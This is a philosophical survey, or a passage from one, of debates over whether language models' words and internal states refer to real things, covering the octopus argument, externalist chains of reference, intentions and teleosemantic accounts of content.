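Images, tools and feedback put the second premise in doubt. Bender and Koller allowed for this by exempting systems whose training adds grounding data, such as photographs that accompany the text. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, already took both images and text as input. A model that runs its own programs and reads the results gets the input-output pairs that the Java case withholds. Even GitHub's text contains a weak version of these pairs in unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize them. That seems doubtful, since a network that learns to predict the specified result has learned something about what the code does. Human feedback also adds information that the text lacked. As *The Dangers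 of Underclaiming* (2021) notes, the argument supports no strong prediction about models whose training is mostly, but not exclusively, language modeling. In its strict form, it therefore applies to base models trained only on text, not to the usual chatbot. It is unclear how far a little grounding spreads, since a captioned photograph of a footbridge does not obviously help a model understand the word "mortgage".

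The third premise is harder to assess. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that encode its words, onto embeddings from vision models accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept from the text embeddings alone. The relations among words thus resemble those among pictures, so the text and the photographs in the dog example have more in common than Bender and Koller suggest. But if researchers fit the mapping using words whose pictures they already know, they have supplied part of the missing link themselves.

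A chatbot's performance is a poor test of the argument. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks, but it has usually been trained with feedback and often on images, and its training text includes survival guides, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller also wrote that if programs learned to translate accurately from unpaired texts in two languages, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding after all. A defender can say the same about any task done in words, but then success at such tasks can't count for or against the argument.

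Even if all three premises are true, the octopus may still represent the islands indirectly. Bender and Koller themselves call what it learned "a reflection" of the speakers' intents and of the meaning relation. If it has learned to expect talk of fallen coconuts after talk of storms, it has a state that correlates with events on the islands, though it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the related point that Bender and Koller are, strictly speaking, asking whether models understand language, not whether the models' internal states represent things outside language.

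### What a language model is a model of

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant takes the word "model" literally. Physicists use equations to learn about a pendulum, and walkers use a map to learn about a city. The pendulum and the city are the *targets* of these models. Philosophers of science disagree about what makes something a model's target, and Ruyant applies their answers to language models.

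If a model's target is whatever the model resembles, Ruyant thinks the best candidate is the structure of natural language, meaning the grammar and concepts that a competent speaker has mastered. There is some evidence for this in BERT, an early language model, where researchers have found components that follow specific grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. But developers filter insults and sexual vocabulary out of the training text and favor text that resembles Wikipedia, so the training text may not be a fair sample of a language. Models also store facts that a competent speaker needn't know, such as that the International Astronomical Union took Pluto off the list of planets in 2006, and users rely on those facts. The whole model resembles a mixture of grammar, facts, anecdotes and the developers' aims, which Ruyant considers too jumbled to be a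 target.

He considers only the structure of language as an explanation for the patterns in the training text. But so many texts list the same planets partly because those planets are in the solar system.

Perhaps users' intentions determine what a model represents. On one version of this idea, users suppose that the model resembles its target, whether or not it does, so they would have to know in what respect. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay that people can use without knowing fluid mechanics, because they know that water in the model should flow as water in the bay does. Nobody can say, in the same way, how the billions of weights in a language model should resemble their target.

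On another version, a model represents whatever its users take its inputs and outputs to stand for. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", users could take the output to stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant thinks users who take it to stand for the astronomical object are misusing the model, like someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon. That person's intentions do not turn the map into a bad map of Brussels. He rejects the theory that users' intentions alone determine what a model represents, because it cannot account for misuse.

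This leaves *norms*, the standards of appropriate use that makers, institutions and settled practice set. Ruyant concludes that, by these norms, a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions. These are roughly the texts that would meet the standards its developers apply when they select data and train on human preferences. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go. The fiction can become real, for instance when somebody sends an email that a model drafted, just as a bridge design becomes real when engineers build it.

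Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the target of a language model is linguistic, and admits that they are debatable. The first is that many tokens are not meaningful units. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and nothing in the world corresponds to "ysics". But the letter "g" doesn't stand for part of a bridge either, and the word "bridge" in a guidebook still stands for bridges. The second reason is that models train on texts and not on data about the world, such as molecular data. But a network that trains on molecular data receives numbers that chemists and their instruments recorded, not the molecules themselves, and people still take its outputs to be about molecules. The third reason is that developers call their products models of language, which is true but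 weak evidence.

The appeal to norms is also hard to reconcile with Ruyant's claim that language models are not designed to be accurate about the external world, so that their fabrications are not a defect. He lists factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. If so, "Venus is a star" is inappropriate because of what Venus is, and nobody could say which texts are appropriate without knowing some astronomy. On a theory that lets settled practice fix the target, the target could also change if developers and users come to treat a chatbot as a source of facts.

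Ruyant's argument therefore supports representation at second hand. He says himself that people can draw conclusions about the world by way of conclusions about language. His account also concerns what a model represents for the people who use it. It leaves open whether the network has an available representation of Venus, one that it uses in choosing the next token. (Some supporters of teleosemantics do make a claim about the network, namely that pretraining gives its states only the function of tracking which words occur together.)

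*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a stricter version of the view. People can remove the quotation marks from "There is a footbridge at the end of Mill Lane" and check at the river whether it is true. A language model works inside a "quoted environment" and never makes that check, so it learns patterns in what people say about the world rather than patterns in the world. This is an accurate description of pretraining on text, but many patterns in what people say exist because of patterns in the world.

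*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats text as an observation channel, like the readings of an instrument, from which a learner could infer what produced it. The paper predicts that the learner would recover relations and causes better than exact quantities and appearances. For example, letters from a town's residents will make it clear that a footbridge leads to the mill, but few will mention the height of its deck. The paper also holds that ordinary language models learn only relations within text, and it proposes a different approach for recovering what produced the text. Othello-GPT is at least a small counterexample, since it recovered the state of the board through ordinary next-token training.

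### Statements cut off from their evidence

Even if a model can recover facts from text, its statements might not lead back to the evidence for them. Kelly (2026) argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that they don't, because language models learn by compression. The more probable a network makes the correct next token, the fewer bits a program needs to store it, so lowering the network's loss also shortens the encoding of the text.

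Compression exploits recurring patterns, which Kelly calls *statistical structure*. These include grammar, the conventions of a genre and the usual look of a citation. He calls the recoverable relation between a statement and the particular evidence it came from *indexical structure*. Compression does not preserve these relations because each belongs to a single occasion. A model learns when people write "Smith (2019) shows that" (an invented citation, not Brian Cantwell Smith's book), but when it outputs those words, they are a likely continuation and do not refer to a particular text.

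Suppose a woman sees a flood carry off the Mill Lane footbridge. She tells a reporter, who writes: "The Mill Lane footbridge collapsed early on Tuesday, according to a resident who saw it fall." A reader who doubts this can ask the reporter, who has the woman's phone number. Three websites copy the sentence, and one of them leaves out the resident. All four versions end up in a training corpus, along with thousands of reports of other bridges that collapsed according to residents, police officers or engineers. Each report adjusts the same weights a little. After training, the network has some tendency to say that this bridge fell and a much stronger tendency to write about collapses the way such reports usually do.

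A year later, a user asks about the bridge and the model answers, "The Mill Lane footbridge collapsed early on Tuesday, according to a local resident." The answer is true, but the model might well have mentioned a resident even if the only witness had been a police officer. The newspaper used the phrase to refer to the woman with the dog, while the model used it only because such sentences tend to end that way. The user also can't tell which Tuesday it was.

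Kelly says that larger models will be right more often and their citations will look more convincing, but the process will still not pass through the evidence. A chatbot that searches the web and links to the newspaper story restores the connection to the evidence. Kelly replies that the search component, not the network that generates the text, restores it. That seems correct, but it means his law applies to the network and not to the whole system.

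The claim that compression keeps only what recurs is too strong. Millière and Buckner note that deep networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, which have no pattern to find, and that lawsuits against OpenAI document models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word. So a model can sometimes give the right source for a particular claim. Kelly could answer that the model still produced the source's name because the name was likely, not because the model had consulted the source. But people also lose track of their evidence. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could not say where they learned it, and their belief is still about Canberra.

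Kelly says his law is compatible with a model's internal states being about things in the world. In a companion paper, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, he even holds that models compress the conceptual and causal structure that language expresses, and not only the text. On his account, a model can represent the world at second hand even though its statements can no longer be traced back to any witness. The missing link to evidence matters more for assertoric commitment than for representation, because a model without search can't pass a challenge on to the claim's source, as the clerk at the tourist office could. It can only produce more text about where the claim probably came from.

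### A world within

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi comes closest to saying that the world is not represented at all. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that a mind combines what it receives into a unified world, a process he called *synthesis*. In a 2024 article, Fazi argued that language models also perform a kind of synthesis, relating their internal vectors to one another in an orderly whole even though they have no connection to the things that words refer to. A model links the English "sea" to the Italian "mare" without any memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean. *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* calls the result "a representational world within". Fazi does not credit the model with a self, but she regards its output as real language, not an imitation.

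Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that there is only one world, and that language models intervene in it as everything else does. He relies on Donald Davidson's 1974 argument against the idea that people with different conceptual schemes live in different worlds. Davidson identified a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another, so a truly separate scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. But if we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to consider it a language. If we can translate most of it, we must already agree with its speakers about a great deal, and can identify particular disagreements only against that background.

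Denson points out that we understand what language models write. When a chatbot invents a book, we call this a hallucination because we take the sentence to be about real books. In his view, a model's output is connected to the world only indirectly and in the aggregate, through all the people whose beliefs shaped the training text. Those people serve as the model's senses. He does not claim that each sentence refers to the world on its own, or that each word inherits its reference from earlier speakers.

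Fazi answers that a hallucination is an error only for the people who read it. The model has produced a likely continuation, as it always does. People and models exchange tokens, but not necessarily meanings. She counts three worlds: the model's, ours, and a shared one that still has to be built, as it would if aliens landed on Earth. She also thinks Davidson misunderstood his opponents, including Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists before and after a revolution work in different worlds. Kuhn later said that the mismatch between their languages affects only some groups of terms, so different worlds need not make translation impossible.

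Denson's use of Davidson has a gap. Davidson's method of interpretation starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and Denson concedes that a language model holds nothing true in the ordinary sense. The argument may show that readers have to interpret the output as being about their own world. But readers would do the same with a poem that waves had somehow traced on a beach, and they would learn nothing about the waves from doing so. A model's output is connected to the world indirectly, through the training text.

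Fazi's position has a more serious problem. She writes that the outputs are true for the model insofar as they are coherent with its encodings. If so, almost none of its outputs could be false on its own terms, apart from slips such as an unlucky random choice of token, and a state that can almost never be wrong barely qualifies as a representation. An internal, coherent structure can also be about something outside it. The clerk drew a coherent street plan without leaving the office, and it is still a plan of the city. Fazi is right that a text-only model has no direct access to the world, but it follows only that any access it has is indirect, which is Denson's view. To show that the model's world is separate from ours, she would also have to show that its internal structure does not correspond to the things people write about, which requires evidence from inside the networks.

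## The view that a model's words refer to real things

Some philosophers think a language model's words can refer to real things whatever the network's internal structure. They rely on *externalism* about reference, the theory that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how the word reached the speaker.

### Chains of use

Saul Kripke argued that people can use a name to refer to someone without knowing enough to single that person out. He was opposing the view, once held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Somebody who hears of Richard Feynman in the marketplace may know only that he is a famous physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from other famous physicists, but can still talk about Feynman. On Kripke's account, Feynman's parents named their baby and talked about him to friends,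 and the name passed from one speaker to the next. The person in the marketplace refers to the man at the start of this chain and needn't remember any of the links.

A speaker can use a name to refer to someone even when the speaker's only information about that person is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read exactly one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's information, Luke would have said something true about Gödel.

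Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech. But someone who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has said something false, so the two words refer to different trees even when that person uses them. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labor, in which ordinary speakers rely on experts who can tell the trees apart. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each community had learned to use the word for the liquid on its own planet.

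### How a model could inherit reference

Ants crawling in the sand might happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about Peano, because nothing connects it with him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's output is more like Luke's message than like the trail. People often think the opposite, because a model has only ever received strings of symbols. But Mandelkern and Linzen argue that those strings have histories, and that the uses of "Peano" in the training text trace back to Peano.

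This reply is compatible with Bender and Koller's claim that a learner can't recover the link between words and things from text alone. Luke can't recover it either, since everything he has read would lead him to identify Gödel as the referent. But a word can refer to something even if its user can't work out what. On this view, even the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts.

Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name for him. Mandelkern and Linzen treat the models' fairly normal conversation as some evidence that they belong, but leave the question open. The main difficulty is that a speaker may have to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as the community uses it. Small children manage this with no idea of what a speech community is, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of models than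 of children. They also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. The example is persuasive evidence that such isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so he has the kind of intentions that a model may lack.

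Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to explain reference without intentions, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch thinks the condition is meant to exclude such cases. When a speaker first picks up a name, something has to ensure that the speaker will go on using it as others do, and in people an intention does this. After that, people mostly use names automatically, and it is enough that they never decide to use the name for something else. According to Koch, training can take the place of the initial intention in a language model, because it builds the model to use words as they are used in the training texts. A model without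 intentions also can't decide later to use a name for something else.

Developers can still start a new chain of reference on a model's behalf. Anthropic's chatbot uses "Claude" as its own name, although the text on which models train mentions many older Claudes. People chose the new bearer of the name, so a human decision started the new chain. Koch accepts that models continue human usage because of how developers happen to build them, and that developers could train one to depart from it.

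Koch's conclusion covers proper names and *paradigm terms*, which are words that people attach to samples and then extend to everything of the same type. Paradigm terms include words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", and for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, is writing about what words refer to, not what speakers refer to, so all three could be right even if no model itself ever refers to anything.

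### Whether meaning needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, and that models can't have the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, thinks it's the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true. If they're right, her intention to talk about the animal helped settle what "bat" meant.

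They extend this to unambiguous words, because any mark could have meant something else under other conventions. The intentions they require can be implicit, though. Sita doesn't have to think about English; it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

They argue that a model has nothing equivalent. Tokens are often meaningless fragments, and the model learns only to predict them. Developers can train the same kind of network on protein data, and nothing in the network marks its vectors as standing for words. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment.

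That last claim is true only of the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models replace each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. A model writing about caves can therefore have a different state for "bat" from one writing about cricket. If that state leads it to output "bat", the process resembles Sita's implicit intention fairly closely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the state is a concept of the animal. But their case then depends on whether a model's internal states can be about real things, which the example of Sita doesn't settle.

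Names with many bearers raise another problem. Koch thinks that models' names would also refer on Gareth Evans's theory, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to a similar theory that the main source for "Muhammad" might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. A model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer. An example in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests an answer. A father and son, both named Samuel, share an e-mail account, and a bank's computer sends them a message addressed to "SAMUEL". The name refers to whichever of them filled in the bank's form, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Similarly, the name in the credit report comes from the customer's record, which the model receives in its prompt, so its causal chain leads back to the customer.

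Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar and word patterns of English but very different meanings. A model trained on this community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning rather than to meaning itself. Externalists can accept this. The two models would be like the people of Earth and Twin Earth before chemistry, who were alike internally. Their words would still have different referents because they have different histories.

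Anyone who holds that model outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take the word to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. This is a reasonable explanation of how meaningless text could be useful. A drawback is that, on this account, when a chatbot appears to falsely accuse a real person of a crime, its text makes no false statement about that person, and readers only treat it as if it did.

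### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy want to be able to say that a model's sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" is false, and not merely false on some reader's interpretation. But they are *internalists*, who explain meaning through the human mind, and they reject the externalist account of why the sentence is false.

Baggio and Murphy object, among other things, that the argument doesn't cover every kind of word. "Democracy" and "love" have histories of use, but they think those histories lead back to concepts rather than things in the world. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when somebody is speaking, and it's unclear where a language model is. This objection limits Koch's conclusion but doesn't refute it, since he makes the claim only for names and paradigm terms. A model may also be able to refer to a place with "here"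 without knowing where it is. On a map board by a river, "You are here" refers to the spot where the board stands, though the board has no sense of its own location.

Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection is that people refer and words do not, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson had argued in 1950. Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same shapes, and Baggio and Murphy say the difference is in the minds of the people involved. They ask whether it would matter to philosophy if a model learned fluent English only from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out sentences, and they consider the answer obvious. However, externalists would expect such a model to differ from one trained on Wikipedia, because no history connects the ants with Peano. The example therefore seems to support Mandelkern and Linzen.

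Baggio and Murphy replace reference with *aboutness*. A model's summary of research on electrons is about electrons because it has the same subject matter as it would if a human had written it, so people can check it against the facts. This is quite close to what Koch wanted, and to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, since all three had already set aside whether the model itself refers. The two sides still disagree about what explains the connection between the summary and electrons, but both can say that a mistaken summary is wrong about electrons.

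### Reference by design

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot's words refer, and its statements can be true or false, because of what its designers made it to do rather than because of chains of use. Training treats human posts only as data about which words follow which, so what the posters meant makes no difference, just as what Kant meant would make no difference to a researcher counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The paper compares ChatGPT to a thermostat that correctly displays 70.3 degrees. The thermostat displays a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to show the temperature, and ChatGPT's makers similarly designed it to give true answers.

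The comparison with counting leaves out that the researcher ends up with a number, whereas the model outputs the words again. It outputs "Peano" because people wrote "Peano" in the texts on which it trained. The essay also holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model, which had never trained on human writing, would not state truths. But such a duplicate would have no designers either, so the example can't show whether a model needs designers or training on human writing to state truths.

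Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the second team's model to produce meaningful text. Externalists should be cautious about this argument, because they already accept that two identical things can differ in meaning if they have different histories. A better reason to doubt that design is enough is that ChatGPT's designers have never heard of most of the people it names, so they can't have chosen a referent for each name. At most they intended each name to refer to whoever it refers to in human writing, and that intention works only if something connects the model's names to human writing. Design may well explain why a false answer counts as a failure, but the chains are still needed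 to explain whom the answer is about.

### A name that no earlier text used

Lederman and Mahowald examine *bibliotechnism*, their name for the idea that language models, like libraries or photocopiers, pass on what people have written and originate nothing. If a page with the word "Shakespeare" on it blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the word on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. Its reference is *derivative* because it depends on what the original author wrote.

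Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but bibliotechnism can account for them. A simple program that swaps names might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false, but it is meaningful because its name and structure come from human text. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar in a more sophisticated way.

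New names are harder for an externalist to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. Marion Starlight is plausibly Robespierre. If the model had written "Robespierre", an externalist could trace the name back through the training text to the man. But presumably nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before, so the chain goes back only as far as this conversation. On Kripke's account, a chain begins when somebody attaches a name to a person. The user can't have done this in the ordinary way, because the user didn't know whom the model would pick.

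A bibliotechnist could reply that the new name is short for the description, and that every word in the description has inherited its meaning. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description. But this description isn't very exact, since Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the same purge. Even with a perfect description, something has to make the new name stand for the person described. No earlier text contains that link, so the model can't have copied it.

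Lederman and Mahowald consider who might have linked the name to Robespierre. The people who rated the model's answers in training might have done so, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task nearly as well. The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random program could produce the same prompt by chance, and they judge that the answer would still refer to Robespierre. They find it more promising to say that readers supply the link, but readers can also find meaning in marks the wind has made in sand.

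They also describe a task in which even the object is new. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. Grindrod suggests that, on Evans's theory, models can use names but can't be *producers* of a naming practice, meaning the people whose dealings with a thing keep its name attached to it. That is plausible for Robespierre, whom models know only through text, but less plausible for a picture that the model has just drawn and that is still in its input.

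Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They treat as a serious possibility *interpretationism*, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. Anyone who thinks this theory might be true should count models' use of new names as some evidence that they have intentions.

One answer about Marion Starlight is weak evidence, though. A model that hadn't settled on a specific person could have written the same description and picked someone only when a later question required it. Researchers could test this by rerunning the conversation many times from the same point and asking where Marion Starlight was born. If the answer is always Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, the name probably already referred to a specific person. If the answer is sometimes Decize, Saint-Just's birthplace,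 the model probably hadn't settled on anyone yet.

### Which combinations remain open

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies the positions in this debate. Words have *inferential* meaning if they stand in the right relations to other words, as "car" does to "vehicle". They might also refer to things, either because the model's internal structure resembles the world or because of outside causes such as chains of use. Some philosophers accept the outside causes only for chatbots that have learned from human feedback. Accepting or rejecting each of these four claims gives 16 combinations, or 12 if outside causes can't establish reference both for all models and only for chatbots. Søgaard finds defenders for five and adds a sixth.

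| Defenders | Inferential meaning | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | no | no | no |
| Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | yes | no | no |
| Søgaard's earlier papers | yes | yes | no |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | yes | no | yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | yes | no | only for chatbots |
| Søgaard | yes | yes | yes |

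Søgaard thinks a criterion based only on outside causes is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would have the right causal connection to human text, but it would hardly understand language. This is a good objection to a theory of understanding, but Koch and Mandelkern and Linzen are defending a claim about reference, and Luke shows how little understanding reference takes. Lederman and Mahowald even accept that a program which copies single words at random from human text produces words that refer, though not meaningful sentences. Such a program would have reference without inferential meaning, a combination that isn't in the table.

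Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots' words refer by imagining a model that is already good enough for feedback training to leave its weights unchanged. On that view, the words of the copy that went through the training would refer, while those of an identical copy that did not would fail to refer, which Søgaard considers absurd. But anyone who thinks outside causes determine what words refer to, including Søgaard, has to accept some cases like this.

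Internal structure and chains of use are compatible sources of reference, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other. Søgaard expects internal structure to matter more for words such as color terms, and chains of use to matter more for proper names. The Peano example supports the claim about names, since Luke's information fits Gödel but the name still refers to Peano. The externalist argument doesn't rule out internal reference, and whether models have it depends on what researchers find inside them.

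### Reference without a stake

If the externalists are right, a model's sentence about the footbridge on Mill Lane is about that footbridge and has ontological commitments. But the same sentence in a guidebook has them too, so they are not enough for the existential commitment Smith wanted, which requires the system itself to have something at stake.

Externalism explains how people can name things they have never encountered by pointing to others who have, such as those who met Feynman or can tell an elm from a beech. Because this explanation relies on other people's contact with the object, it can't also show that the person or machine now using the word has any. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related complaint that externalism doesn't fully explain what reference is, if reference is more than a causal chain. Relying on experts also differs from deference in Smith's sense,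 because a speaker who lets botanists decide which trees are elms has not yet corrected any belief in response to a tree.

Smith could have accepted nearly all of Koch's claims, because he already held that computers' states are about things and that representation depends on social practices.

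## The view that a model's internal states are about real things

A chain of past use may connect the word "Kraków" in a model's output with the city, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the model stands for Kraków. The network might produce the word from stored patterns of which words follow which, without any internal state that tracks the city. Several philosophers think language models do have such states. Their arguments draw on theories of content developed for animals and people, and on experiments in which researchers read or alter a network's internal activity.

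### Three theories of content

A theory of content explains what makes a state represent one thing and not another. It can't assume that somebody already interprets the state, because that person's interpretation would need explaining too.

*Causal* or *informational* theories start from correlation. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this with a quantity from information theory. If *R* is a state of a network and *z* is a feature such as the latitude of a city, the mutual information between them is

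$$I(R; z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where *H*(*R*) is the entropy of *R*, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and *H*(*R* | *z*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *z*. If latitude makes no difference to the state, the result is 0.

Every effect carries information about its causes, so correlation alone is too common to count as representation. Most informational theories therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. Error is still hard to explain. Suppose zebras cause a certain state in a zoo visitor, and painted mules occasionally cause it too. The state correlates best with "zebra or painted mule", so a theory that relies on correlation would count the state as correct when a mule causes it. Landau and Keren call this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

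*Structural* theories start from the idea that a set of states represents a set of things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as with the city map and the rat's inner map. But such matches are easy to find, even between unrelated things. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. This match is of no use to the frog. For it to count as representation, the frog would have to exploit it, so that the frog's success depended on how good the match was.

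*Teleosemantic* theories explain what a state represents by its function. Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces them to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive, which is why hearts still exist. Likewise, if evolution or learning preserved a state because it tracked something, the state has the function of tracking that thing. These theories allow for error because a state, like a heart, can fail to perform its function.

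This theory implies that if lightning in a swamp happened to assemble a perfect duplicate of a person, the duplicate's states would at first be about nothing, because they would have no history. Landau and Keren point out that the theory would also exclude language models if only evolution could supply that history. Nicholas Shea's version, which several writers on language models adopt, also counts learning from feedback.

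### How training could give a state a function

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything by themselves. He imagined a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same difficulty for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

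Harnad's solution was to connect the symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another, and leaves open how the sensory representations connect to the world. They conclude that adding pictures is not enough to make that connection. The model CLIP, for example, learns to pair photographs with captions, and its training measures only whether the pairings are correct.

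In their own solution, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have preserved the state because it carried that information. They think the information is easy to find because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The text connects a model to the world indirectly, but in their view people also rely on indirect connections.

The function is harder to establish, and the argument for it relies on posttraining. If raters prefer whichever answer contains more truth, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce the truer answers. Because those states helped by carrying information about the facts, they acquire the function of tracking the facts. A state that leads the model to misstate which river a footbridge crosses has therefore malfunctioned, even if the resulting sentence is common in print. The model needn't be very accurate,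 since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. People can describe any state of the world in a vast number of ways. A network needs fewer parameters to track that state than to memorize the descriptions, so training to predict text could select for internal states that track the world. They expect this mainly in limited domains such as board games. The argument gives a reason to look for such internal states, but training does not always find the ones that would be useful.

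Grindrod finds it odd that feedback training, "a relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model's states are about anything, given that base models are already so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability is a separate matter, since simple animals have states that are about the world and a very impressive system might have none. This seems right, but they also accept the consequence that Søgaard considers absurd, that two models with identical weights could differ in what their states are about because only one went through feedback training. No experiment on the networks could reveal the difference. If teleosemantics is correct, researchers who want to know what a state is about need the training records as well as the network.

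A function of this kind sets a standard by which a state can be wrong about the world, but it does not commit the model to the existence of what the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models know or understand anything.

### Whether feedback tracks facts or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It holds that a pretrained network's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them toward what people believe, as expressed in text and in raters' judgments. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) likewise holds that a model's training history gets its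 connection to the world from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that evolution shaped to feed and flee, and that it explains much less about systems trained to produce adequate language.

The challenge is serious because raters reward what they think is true, like the rater who hasn't heard about the flood, so a false answer that convinces the rater still earns the reward. By contrast, on Shea's account, frogs snap at small black flying things because those things have usually been flies. A pellet of the same size and color doesn't feed the frog, whatever anyone thinks of it.

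Even so, "what people believe" is often a poor explanation of what feedback selects for. Thousands of raters learned from different teachers and atlases that Kraków is south of Warsaw, and they agree because it is. A state that tracks the city's location will match a new rater's judgment without any information about that rater. But when raters share a mistake, only their belief explains the reward. Whether we take a model's states to be about the world or about people's beliefs should therefore depend on the subject, and we should favor the world on subjects where raters are independent and mostly right.

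Some training also doesn't depend on human opinion. When developers train models to write code that has to pass automatic tests, the reward depends on what the code does. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on combinations of images, language, bodily states and movements. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot produce a certain result in the room. The ICML paper's conclusion about human beliefs is much less plausible for these systems than for a chatbot that learned only from text and ratings.

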